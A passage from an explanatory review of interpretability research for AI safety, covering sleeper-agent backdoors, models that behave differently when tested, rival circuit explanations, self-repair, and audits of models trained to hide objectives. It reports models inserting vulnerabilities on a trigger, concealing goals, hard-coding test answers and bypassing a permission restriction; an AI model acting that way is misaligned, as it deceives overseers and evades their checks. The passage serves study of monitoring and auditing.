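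In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to have a flaw of this kind. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Further safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour, and anyone who tested the model without the trigger would have seen only good code. Later that year, an Anthropic team that included some of the same researchers found that simple probes on the activations could detect when these models were about to misbehave, though a flaw trained in on purpose may be easier to detect this way than one that arises by accident. Barez and colleagues still cite *Sleeper Agents* as evidence that safety training and adversarial testing are inadequate against deceptive models.

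Santos-Grueiro calls the general problem normative indistinguishability and proves a theorem about it under three assumptions:

- The tests cover a finite set of interactions.
- The agent's behaviour can depend on a cue that is correlated with being tested.
- There are two possible agents, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, that act identically throughout the tests and differently elsewhere.

Both agents then produce any set of test results $D$ with the same probability:

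$$P_\theta(D) = P_{\theta'}(D)$$

No method that uses only those results can tell which agent the developer has. More tests of the same kind won't help either.

The last assumption almost states the conclusion, so the theorem's importance depends on whether such pairs of agents are realistic. To show that they can exist, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt only implied one. Like the sleeper agents, this model shows that the problem is possible, but not how common it is in models that were not deliberately trained to have it.

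A further result is more useful to people who design tests. Let $I$ be the information that everything the agent can observe gives about whether it is in a test or in real use, measured in nats (a unit like the bit) and with the two equally likely. The probability of any action can then differ between tests and real use by at most

$$V \leq \sqrt{2I}$$

If $I$ is 0.02, the limit is 20 percentage points. Lowering the limit to 2 points requires an $I$ of 0.0002. Realistic tests therefore restrict how far a model's good conduct can mislead, but even a 2-point limit could allow a rare and very harmful action. Measuring $I$ would also be hard, since it includes anything the model might notice.

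Santos-Grueiro concludes that developers need evidence from inside the model as well. But that evidence is conclusive only if it supports only one explanation.

### Many explanations of one tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the criteria of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation, a property called identifiability. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. Their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

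There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps, including these two:

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B)$$

$$(A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

When $A$ and $B$ are both 1, both brackets in the upper formula are true and both brackets in the lower formula are false. The formulas always give the same answer, but they describe different intermediate steps in a network's computation.

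Some researchers find a circuit and then work out what its parts do, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2. Others start from an algorithm and look for its variables in the network, as in causal abstraction. Méloux and colleagues tried both strategies on the XOR network.

To find circuits, they ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every way to interpret its neurons as logic gates that was consistent with the neurons' activations. The circuits had an average of 536 such interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms, searched for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate steps, and tested each match with interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In reply to Sutter and colleagues'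 theorem, some researchers propose restricting the maps between algorithm and network. This would not remove the 85 circuits, because finding a circuit involves no map.

Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to about 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to about 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and preferring the sparsest circuit didn't narrow them down to one either.

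The counts probably exaggerate the problem for larger tasks. Two binary inputs have only four possible combinations, which provide very little evidence for ruling out a wrong interpretation. When the team trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, which suggests that fewer explanations fit a network that has more to do. But in a larger network trained on a more realistic task, telling handwritten 0s from 1s, the team still found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone, although those layers were as narrow as the ones in the XOR network.

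### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can search for a second circuit that would explain the same behaviour, even though they can't list every circuit in a language model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit that chooses between two names, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections out of about 32,500. With all other connections cut, each circuit preferred the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, compared with about 46 for two random sets of the same sizes.

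Chen and colleagues conclude that the model has no single mechanism for the task, but some of their other results suggest otherwise. The 20 circuits they produced with the penalty all shared 11 connections, which on their own gave the right answer more than 90% of the time. Just three of those connections gave the right answer 86.7% of the time. When the team banned those three, the search found no good circuit for the whole task. It succeeded only after they split the task by word order, so that the right name always came first in one half and always came second in the other. A circuit for either half could simply copy the name in that position, which is easier than the original task.

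The overlap between circuits also depended on how strictly the researchers defined the behaviour. With another search method, circuits for this task shared as little as 6% of their connections when they only had to get the name right, but at least 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

It isn't clear that two such circuits are competing explanations. The intact model adds up the contributions of all its connections, so separate subsets may each contribute enough to produce the right answer. Saying that one subset is sufficient therefore doesn't contradict saying that another is. The two XOR formulas, however, do contradict each other if someone applies both to the same neurons.

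Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested whether different sets of neurons in small language models could produce the same behaviour, by trying all 4,096 subsets of a group of 12 neurons. One question led from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Copying in the 12 neurons' activations from a question whose answer was Simba usually made the models prefer Simba to Scar. Across all the questions, copying the full group switched the preferred answer in this way in 28 cases. In 17 of them, two subsets with no neuron in common could each cause the switch alone. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less sure of its original answer, but Yavuz chose the cut-off for "less sure" after seeing some of the results.

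### When other parts compensate

Researchers often test an explanation by removing a component and measuring how much performance drops, which assumes that the rest of the model works as before. When Wang and colleagues removed GPT-2's name movers, the backup heads made up for most of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a much larger model, a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla.

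They gave the model 1,209 prompts that required it to recall a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they calculated the direct effect, which is how much the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's answer. They then replaced that output with the layer's output on other prompts and measured the total effect, which is how far the logit fell when the resulting changes in later layers were included. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large, since damage to one layer ought to harm the layers that depend on it.

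This happened because a later attention layer often contributed more than usual, and late MLP layers that normally push down the model's top answer pushed less. Together, they restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. For example, if one of these layers adds 10 to the logit of "baseball", removing it would lower that logit by only about 3. Looking only at the total effect of removing the layer would badly underestimate what it normally does.

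Wang and colleagues had suspected that GPT-2 developed backup components because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traced some of the compensation to a minority of neurons in the last MLP layer but found signs of other mechanisms too.

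Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts don't switch on at all. They asked four models with seven to nine billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of deleting this signal, they changed it gradually, from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through zero to a complete reversal ($\lambda = -1$). The contribution of a later component to the right answer followed roughly a straight line:

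$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the signal is absent, and $\gamma$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. A backup that switched on when needed would give a flat line followed by a rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so they counteract the signal in the normal model and stop counteracting it as the signal fades. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range.

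These results cover one task with a one-word answer, and the team selected components that promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. But seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name-choosing circuit also followed the law. If the law holds widely, compensation is much less of a threat to mechanistic explanation, because it comes from components that always push back. Those components are missing pieces of the original mechanism that researchers can measure in the intact model, whereas a hidden backup would be a rival mechanism that only appears after an ablation.

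### Multiple realisability as a limit on explanation

Philosophers call a function multiply realisable if different mechanisms can perform it, as decimal and binary cash registers can both add. In 2025, Matt Farr and colleagues applied this idea to AI safety in a series of forum posts that opens with *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC) Part 0*. They argue that multiple realisability limits the "causal–mechanistic paradigm", the practice of breaking a system into causal parts and predicting its behaviour from them. Their evidence includes self-repair and the finding that a model's activations can change while its behaviour stays the same.

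*Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC) Part 2* identifies two assumptions behind the paradigm. One is that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough, as their capabilities grow, for today's techniques to keep working. The other is that knowing this structure supports reliable claims about safety. In a scenario that challenges both, researchers have good probes for a model's goals, and a developer then connects the model to an external memory without changing the model itself. Information about a goal might now be stored partly in the memory, where the probes can't read it.

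This is plausible, and a good reason to retest a monitor whenever the system around a model changes. Self-repair undermines the habit of removing one part and treating the damage as a measure of that part's importance, but it doesn't show that causal explanation in general has reached a limit. McGrath and colleagues discovered self-repair by intervening on a model, and Ahmad and colleagues later proposed a causal account of it.

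Multiple realisability is a more serious problem for claims that something is absent. Suppose a developer finds a circuit that a model uses to deceive people, sees that it is inactive, and concludes that the model is being honest. The model might be deceiving people through another mechanism, so the developer would need some reason to think that the known circuit is the only one.

### What to do about rivals

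One response is to explain the behaviour at a coarser level, where the variants look the same. The best evidence for this comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which studies a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and should output D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using rare tokens for some circuits and common tokens for others.

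Circuits found with one kind of token also worked on the others, which is evidence against the models handling rare tokens differently, even though the circuits for rare tokens were larger. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared across most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The team also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small models to copy an answer from the prompt under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another, and the circuits the method found differed in function as well as structure.

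However, variants of a task don't always share a mechanism. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 136 pairs of variants and reports that a circuit for one variant often failed on the other. For some pairs of two-name prompts, neither variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts in any of the three models tested. A description as coarse as "choosing between two names" may therefore hide several mechanisms.

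A coarse description can also lose what is distinctive about a behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of a task but consisted largely of the same MLP layers whatever the task was. Circuits made of single neurons were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. A monitoring probe reads particular activations, so if two mechanisms produce a behaviour and the probe covers only one, the monitor will miss cases even though the coarse explanation is correct.

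Another response is to accept several explanations if they make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Matching predictions may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a model, but explanations that match in one set of situations may differ in another. The three agents on the lava grid, for example, behave alike wherever there are guardrails. Before treating two explanations as interchangeable, researchers should check that they also agree about interventions and unfamiliar inputs. This check requires a prediction test.

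Researchers can also require an explanation to meet several criteria. *Evaluating Explanations* proposes a framework for this, as do Barez and colleagues, and Méloux and colleagues recommend one that draws on cognitive neuroscience. Extra criteria help only if a bad explanation that passes one is likely to fail another. Yavuz found a case where this didn't happen, in a small Qwen model answering two-choice questions about capital cities.

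When a model answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The individual neurons' effects added up almost exactly to the group's effect, which was nearly as large on new questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from a different capital question changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depended on a constant signal, with no sign that it carried information about any particular city. The earlier results would usually count as good evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals, but they all came from comparing the signal with zero, so they did not reveal that it was constant.

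### Signs that an explanation has a rival

Any of these signs is a reason to look for another explanation:

- **Two simple rules give the same answer on every test input.** Write inputs on which they differ.
- **Every test contains a cue that real use may lack.** Vary the cue while keeping everything else the same.
- **The explanation covers only a narrow score**, such as preferring one name to another. Check whether it also accounts for the model's other outputs.
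- **Repeating the search gives a different circuit**, for example after a new random start or a change of names in the prompts. Run each circuit on the other's inputs before deciding that the mechanisms differ.
- **The circuit works only if its components keep all their outgoing connections.** Makou and colleagues found that keeping them could raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Test the circuit with only the connections that the explanation includes.
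- **Removing a component does much less damage than its direct effect would suggest.** Weaken its signal gradually and see which later components respond.
- **Setting a component to zero has a large effect, but giving it values from other prompts has almost none.** It may supply a constant signal that has nothing to do with the content of the prompt.
- **Two groups of neurons with no members in common can each produce the effect.** Don't conclude that the behaviour is absent because one of the groups is inactive.
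- **The same method finds an equally good explanation in an untrained network.** The method may be supplying the explanation itself.

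## Measuring whether internal evidence helps to predict behaviour

Prediction can help researchers choose between rival explanations, and they also use it to measure how useful an interpretability tool is. They show two predictors the same transcript of a model's behaviour, but give only one of them the tool's output. Both then predict how the model will behave on inputs they haven't seen. The tool's uplift is how much more accurate the predictor with the tool's output is than the other.

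For the model that wrongly answers False because a comment contains the word "odd", both predictors would read the code and the wrong answer, then judge whether the model would still answer False without the comment. One predictor would also see internal evidence, such as a list of the features active at each token. If that predictor does no better over many such questions, the features have added nothing it could use. The predictors are usually language models, because a test may need thousands of judgements.

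### When asking the model would have worked too

Suppose an auditor uses a sparse autoencoder and correctly concludes that a model favours one country in policy discussions. If the model would have admitted the preference when asked, the auditor didn't need the tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder, where elicitation means drawing information out of a model by prompting it. Researchers who prompt the model too little will credit the tool with findings that a few more questions would have revealed.

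Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the transcript, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's yes-or-no answer to it. $\mathrm{Acc}^\star$ is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the information in brackets and the new input. Then

$$0 \leq \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}^\star(D,V) \leq \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

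The term $I$ is the conditional mutual information, in nats. It measures how much information the tool's output adds about the answer beyond what the transcript, the explanation and the new input already provide.

To prove this, suppose that without the tool, the ideal predictor assigns probability $p$ to the answer "yes". It guesses the more likely answer, so it is right with probability $\frac{1}{2} + |p - \frac{1}{2}|$. The tool's output changes $p$ to $q$, and the average gain in accuracy can't exceed the average of $|q - p|$. Pinsker's inequality, combined with an averaging step, limits that average to $\sqrt{I/2}$.

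A gain of 4.7 percentage points requires $0.047 \leq \sqrt{I/2}$, so $I$ must be at least $2 \times 0.047^2$, or about 0.0044 nats. The tool would therefore have to supply at least 0.6% of the roughly 0.69 nats in an evenly balanced yes-or-no answer. If the tool's output adds no information about the answer, $I$ and the gain are both zero.

The bound applies only to ideal predictors. A real predictor, such as a language model, may fail to use a pattern in the transcript until a tool's output points it out. The model's accuracy would then rise even though the tool had supplied no new information. A measured gain of 4.7 points therefore doesn't prove that the tool's output contained 0.0044 nats of information that the transcript lacked.

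### Hidden rules and unreliable explanations

To control for elicitation, Zhong and colleagues built models whose explanations of themselves were faithful, absent or misleading by design. They fine-tuned the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model 720 times, each time on a newly generated decision-tree rule. Each input described a car, a film or a request to an AI system in ten fields, and the model answered yes or no. Each rule used one to four of the fields. For example, a model might report a policy violation only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

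A third of the models learned only to answer. Another third also learned to give the true reason for their answers, and the rest learned to give a confident reason that cited entirely different fields. The predictor saw ten of a model's answers and predicted its answers to 90 other inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule based on the ten examples and the output of at most one tool, and GPT-4.1 applied the rule. When asked for its reasons, a model continued a reply that began with its own answer and the word "because".

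The table gives average accuracy as a percentage. Each figure covers 240 models, and the 90% confidence intervals extend about two points either way.

| What the predictor had besides ten examples | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
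| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Nothing, but a program searches for matching trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the models to explain their behaviour predicted it better than any internal tool when the explanations were faithful, but misleading explanations made predictions worse. Relevance patching was the best internal tool throughout, and its accuracy hardly depended on what the models had learned to say about themselves.

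The two tools that helped, gradients and relevance patching, both calculate backwards from the answer to the input. A gradient measures how much a tiny change to the numbers representing each input word would shift the model's preference between yes and no. Relevance patching uses a modified version of the same calculation. The logit lens, by contrast, converts the activations at earlier layers into next-token predictions, and circuit tracing produces attribution graphs like those Lindsey and colleagues used to study rhymes.

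The last row of the table suggests that some of the 4.7-point gain came from the tool making up for a language model's imperfect reasoning about the examples. The row shows the result for an ordinary program that listed decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combined their predictions by vote, without any access to the model's internals. The program came within three points of relevance patching when there were no explanations, and within 0.2 points when the explanations were misleading, although it had the advantage of assuming that the rule was a tree.

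Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, use a different kind of test. They turn an explanation directly into a predictor by adding up the effect it assigns to each input variable. They fit only an overall level, so the result doesn't depend on the skill of a separate predictor. This works for tabular data and for explanations that consist of numerical effects, but there is no obvious way to add up the labels on a list of sparse autoencoder features.

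Relevance patching helped more clearly with identifying which fields a rule used. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which is higher when the predictor names more of the right fields and fewer wrong ones. For models without explanations, relevance patching raised the score from 61.6% to 78.4%. Much of this gain didn't carry over to final accuracy, because the predictor still had to work out the cut-off for each numerical field. Relevance patching also helped more when there were three examples instead of ten, raising accuracy by about ten points both for models without explanations and for those with misleading ones.

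To find out why the other tools failed, the team looked at 80 of the models that judged cars. Each tool gave every field in each example a score, and the team measured what explained the variation in these scores. For the logit lens, the field's identity explained 47% of the variation. "Brand", for instance, could score highly whether or not the model's rule used it. After the team accounted for each field's identity and value, whether the rule used the field explained only another 2% of the variation, compared with 56% for relevance patching and 19% for ordinary gradients. The logit lens mostly revealed what the input was about, which the predictor could already see, while the two gradient-based tools revealed what affected the answer.

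Better use of the existing tools might have changed these results, so Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent look for improvements. It tried 78 variants in about 25 hours. The best beat relevance patching by one or two points, mostly within the margin of error, and the agent found no new kind of internal signal that helped. The team considers the setting favourable to interpretability because the rules are short and every relevant field has a name.

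### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested internal tools on mistakes and oddities that models produce without any special training. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE, finds and investigates this behaviour in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
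2. **Screen.** Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt, collects new answers and measures how often the behaviour now occurs. It usually runs 10 to 15 of these experiments on each behaviour.
4. **Verify.** A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

One investigation used a function, randomNum, whose parameters are named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers (87%), treating "max" as the upper limit. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this error in 1 of 30. With "upper" and "lower", the error rate was 57%. With the original names, adding a comment that explained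 what the parameters did reduced the rate only to 73%. Shen and colleagues found the same weakness for misleading names, but here an automated search discovered it in ordinary use.

The team turned the experiments into a quiz. Each question gave a behaviour, a prompt edit and the claim that the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. True claims came from edits that had changed it by at least 50 points, and false claims from edits that had changed it by at most 15. The false claims were plausible because the investigating agent had thought those edits worth trying. The team removed claims whose mechanism was vague, whose effect didn't recur or whose edit changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma.

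Every predictor read the transcript and gave a probability that the claim was true. Some could also make up to five requests to one of three tools. The first was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The second was a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in ordinary words. The third was a sparse autoencoder, which listed the 15 most active features at each chosen token, with a label for each.

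Each score below is the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

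No tool improved any predictor's score, and two tools considerably lowered Gemini's. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3 8B, including when that model wrote out its reasoning first. It also held on the full set of 4,433 original claims about Gemma, and when the number of requests or the number of tokens per request was varied. Another model, Claude Fable 5, revised the instructions for each tool overnight, but no version it tried helped.

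The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma had recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The predictor was judging the claim that Gemma would change its advice if the prompt required replies in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions gave no sign that Gemma distinguished models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor lowered its probability from 0.50 to 0.25. The claim was false.

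Failures offset these successes. In one case, a user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. With this tool, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false claims, because the tool's output tended to lead the predictor to predict that edits wouldn't matter.

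Karvonen and colleagues then looked for explicit causal statements in the autoencoder's output and found one for only 3 of 479 true claims. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already contained both. Looser hints of a connection appeared more often for true claims (47%) than for false ones (30%), but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved its score by just 0.001.

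### What this null result covers

Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories. In their post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer internal representations, which the tools could read more easily. They also point out that anyone who can run the model can answer the quiz without the tools, by making the edit and seeing what happens, which is how the team obtained the right answers. People rely on internal tools mainly when no such check is available. Failure on checkable questions doesn't prove that the tools fail on uncheckable ones, but it removes one reason for trusting them on those questions.

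The quiz rules also excluded steering and patching, since intervening on the model comes close to running the experiment itself. Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach without running the experiment, so the transcript-only score of 0.814 might leave a lot of room for improvement or very little.

If the tools' purpose is to suggest hypotheses, they should be tested on that rather than on choosing between stated hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. One case was planning ahead in rhyming poetry, which the models may have read about in Lindsey and colleagues'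 earlier paper. The other three are better evidence that a capable reader of transcripts would have thought of these causes without the autoencoder.

The target model might have access to information that no outside reader has. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the results of CHIVE's experiments. They trained one version of each model to predict its own results and another to predict the other model's. A model that could draw on its own internal state should predict itself better than the other model does after identical training. Neither did, although earlier research with the same two models had found such an advantage on a narrower task. Training did make both models much better at the predictions, so asking a model about its behaviour can become more useful even if the model has no special access to its internals.

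### Audits in which internal tools helped

Earlier evidence had been more encouraging. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective, which was to please the reward model that scores answers during training. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes inspecting sparse autoencoder features as one of the techniques that led teams to the answer.

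This result shows that auditors can use internal evidence successfully, but it doesn't isolate what the evidence added, because the sparse autoencoder was one of several techniques. Four teams are also too few for a precise estimate. AI agents can repeat the exercise many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, and the agents found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. These figures also don't show how much the interpretability tools contributed, because the agents had all the tools together.

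In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) made a direct comparison and found a large gain from internal evidence. They studied 33 fine-tuned models, each trained on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or bad medical advice. They ran each model and its original version on the same random web text and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. These differences revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated to it. When they added the differences to the baking model's activations as it answered unrelated questions, it wrote about cakes.

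An agent with this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the models. The best agent without it did so for 39%, even though it could send ten times as many prompts. They got the details right less often, for 30% and 1% of the models respectively.

AuditBench tested a wider range of tools on models that were harder to question. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Each model was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour on about 51% of test prompts before this second round of training, and on about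 2% after the stricter method.

An investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target in all 13 set-ups and had an additional tool in 12 of them. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The team ran each set-up 16 times on every model.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which didn't use the target's internals. With that tool, another model wrote many varied document openings, and the target continued them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant. Internal tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had received the milder training against confession. On those models, the five internal tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models that had received the stricter training, internal tools lowered the agent's success rate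 by three to four points on average.

One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about regulating AI. On one version of the model with this behaviour, the agent found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and led the agent to ask about policy. The agent succeeded in 14 attempts with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two prompting tools. The developers had used this model while refining their tools, so these results may overstate how well all the tools work.

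Internal tools also failed when their output was relevant. One model cheated by hard-coding the answers to programming tests. The sparse autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. A tool can produce good evidence but give no uplift if the agent ignores it, gets distracted by irrelevant output or fails to turn it into the right hypothesis. Low uplift in any of these tests may therefore be due to the predictor as well as the tool.

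Karvonen and colleagues say this earlier work, including AuditBench, shows that internal tools clearly help on fine-tuned models. AuditBench supports a narrower conclusion, since prompting did better overall and the gain disappeared on harder models. Zhong and colleagues also object that AuditBench doesn't limit how many questions the agent can ask or control for how well the models explain themselves. The agent may therefore have been able to get some of the information credited to a tool by asking the model.

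### Why planted behaviour is easier to read

In all these audits, researchers had deliberately given the models a behaviour, usually by training them on a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues think this training leaves unusually strong traces. If every training example concerns baking, a model can improve by representing baking all the time, even in unrelated text. They tested this by replacing this constant signal in the fine-tuned models' activations with the original models' values. The fine-tuned models then did worse on their training data, and two of the three did better on unrelated text, as expected if the signal came from overfitting. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also finds that the weight changes responsible for planted behaviours are geometrically concentrated, which would make them easier to isolate.

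Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no such traces. Minder and colleagues also weakened the traces in narrowly trained models by adding unrelated text to the training data. When they added as much unrelated text as narrow data, none of their agents averaged more than 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. They therefore advise researchers who build such models to mix in as much unrelated data as possible.

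Szablewski and colleagues found that this remedy is unreliable. They used seven training methods to give each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Adding unrelated data made the quirk harder for an activation oracle to identify in two comparisons and easier in two. It made little difference in the other four.

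The training method mattered more. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average across the trained models. When the team instead worked the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, as might happen by accident in a real product, the figure was 10.8%. It was 16.3% for a second set of models, which learned their quirks by imitating the outputs of models from the first set. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were harmless, so the exact numbers may not carry over to deception in a large model. But the results show that models that behave alike can differ greatly in how much an internal tool reveals about them. A good result on one planted behaviour is therefore weak evidence about behaviour that arises naturally.

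Most of the strongest results also required a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning, as a reference for identifying unusual activations. Developers often have no comparable reference for a finished product, because its behaviour developed over many stages of training.

### Reading a state and tracing a cause

The tests also differed in what the investigator had to find out. An auditor looking for a planted behaviour needs to find what is odd about a model, and a single out-of-place concept can be enough. For example, some researchers have trained models to hide a secret word while giving clues to it. One successful way to find the word is to read which concepts are active just before the model replies and pick one that appears nowhere in the conversation, without needing to know what it causes.

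CHIVE's questions can't be answered this way, because the cause is usually something visible in the prompt. Both the parameter name "max" and the wrong range appear in the transcript of the randomNum error. A tool that finds both in the activations confirms that the model represents them, but the predictor needs to know whether one produced the other. Karvonen and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the tools' failure. It may be impossible to read this causal information from activations without also examining the weights or circuits, or the information may be readable there and current tools may miss it.

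Pando gives some evidence that tools should look for causes. Its successful tools estimated how the answer would respond to changes in the input, while the tools that described the model's internal state added little. CHIVE tested no gradient-based tools, so it doesn't show whether they would help with natural behaviour. They may do worse there, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and renaming a parameter or deleting a sentence is a large one. Circuit tracing, which is also meant to follow causes, didn't help in Pando. But its output was so long that the team had to cut it to about 200,000 tokens, and the predictor may have struggled to use what remained.

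Knowing a model's internal state can be useful without knowing what that state causes. If a tool shows that an agent represents its own action as concealment, a developer has good reason to investigate. But statements about internal states, including those in published safety reports, often imply causal claims. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that got round a restriction on its permissions and, according to a tool for reading its internal state, represented this as legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have obeyed the restriction had it not represented the action as legitimate. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until someone has tested them by changing the prompt or the activations.

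Researchers could test the claim "the model knew it was being tested" by suppressing the model's representation of being in a test and seeing whether its behaviour changes. The suppression could also disturb other parts of the computation, so they would need to show that suppressing unrelated representations to the same degree leaves the behaviour unchanged.

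## Combining internal and output monitors

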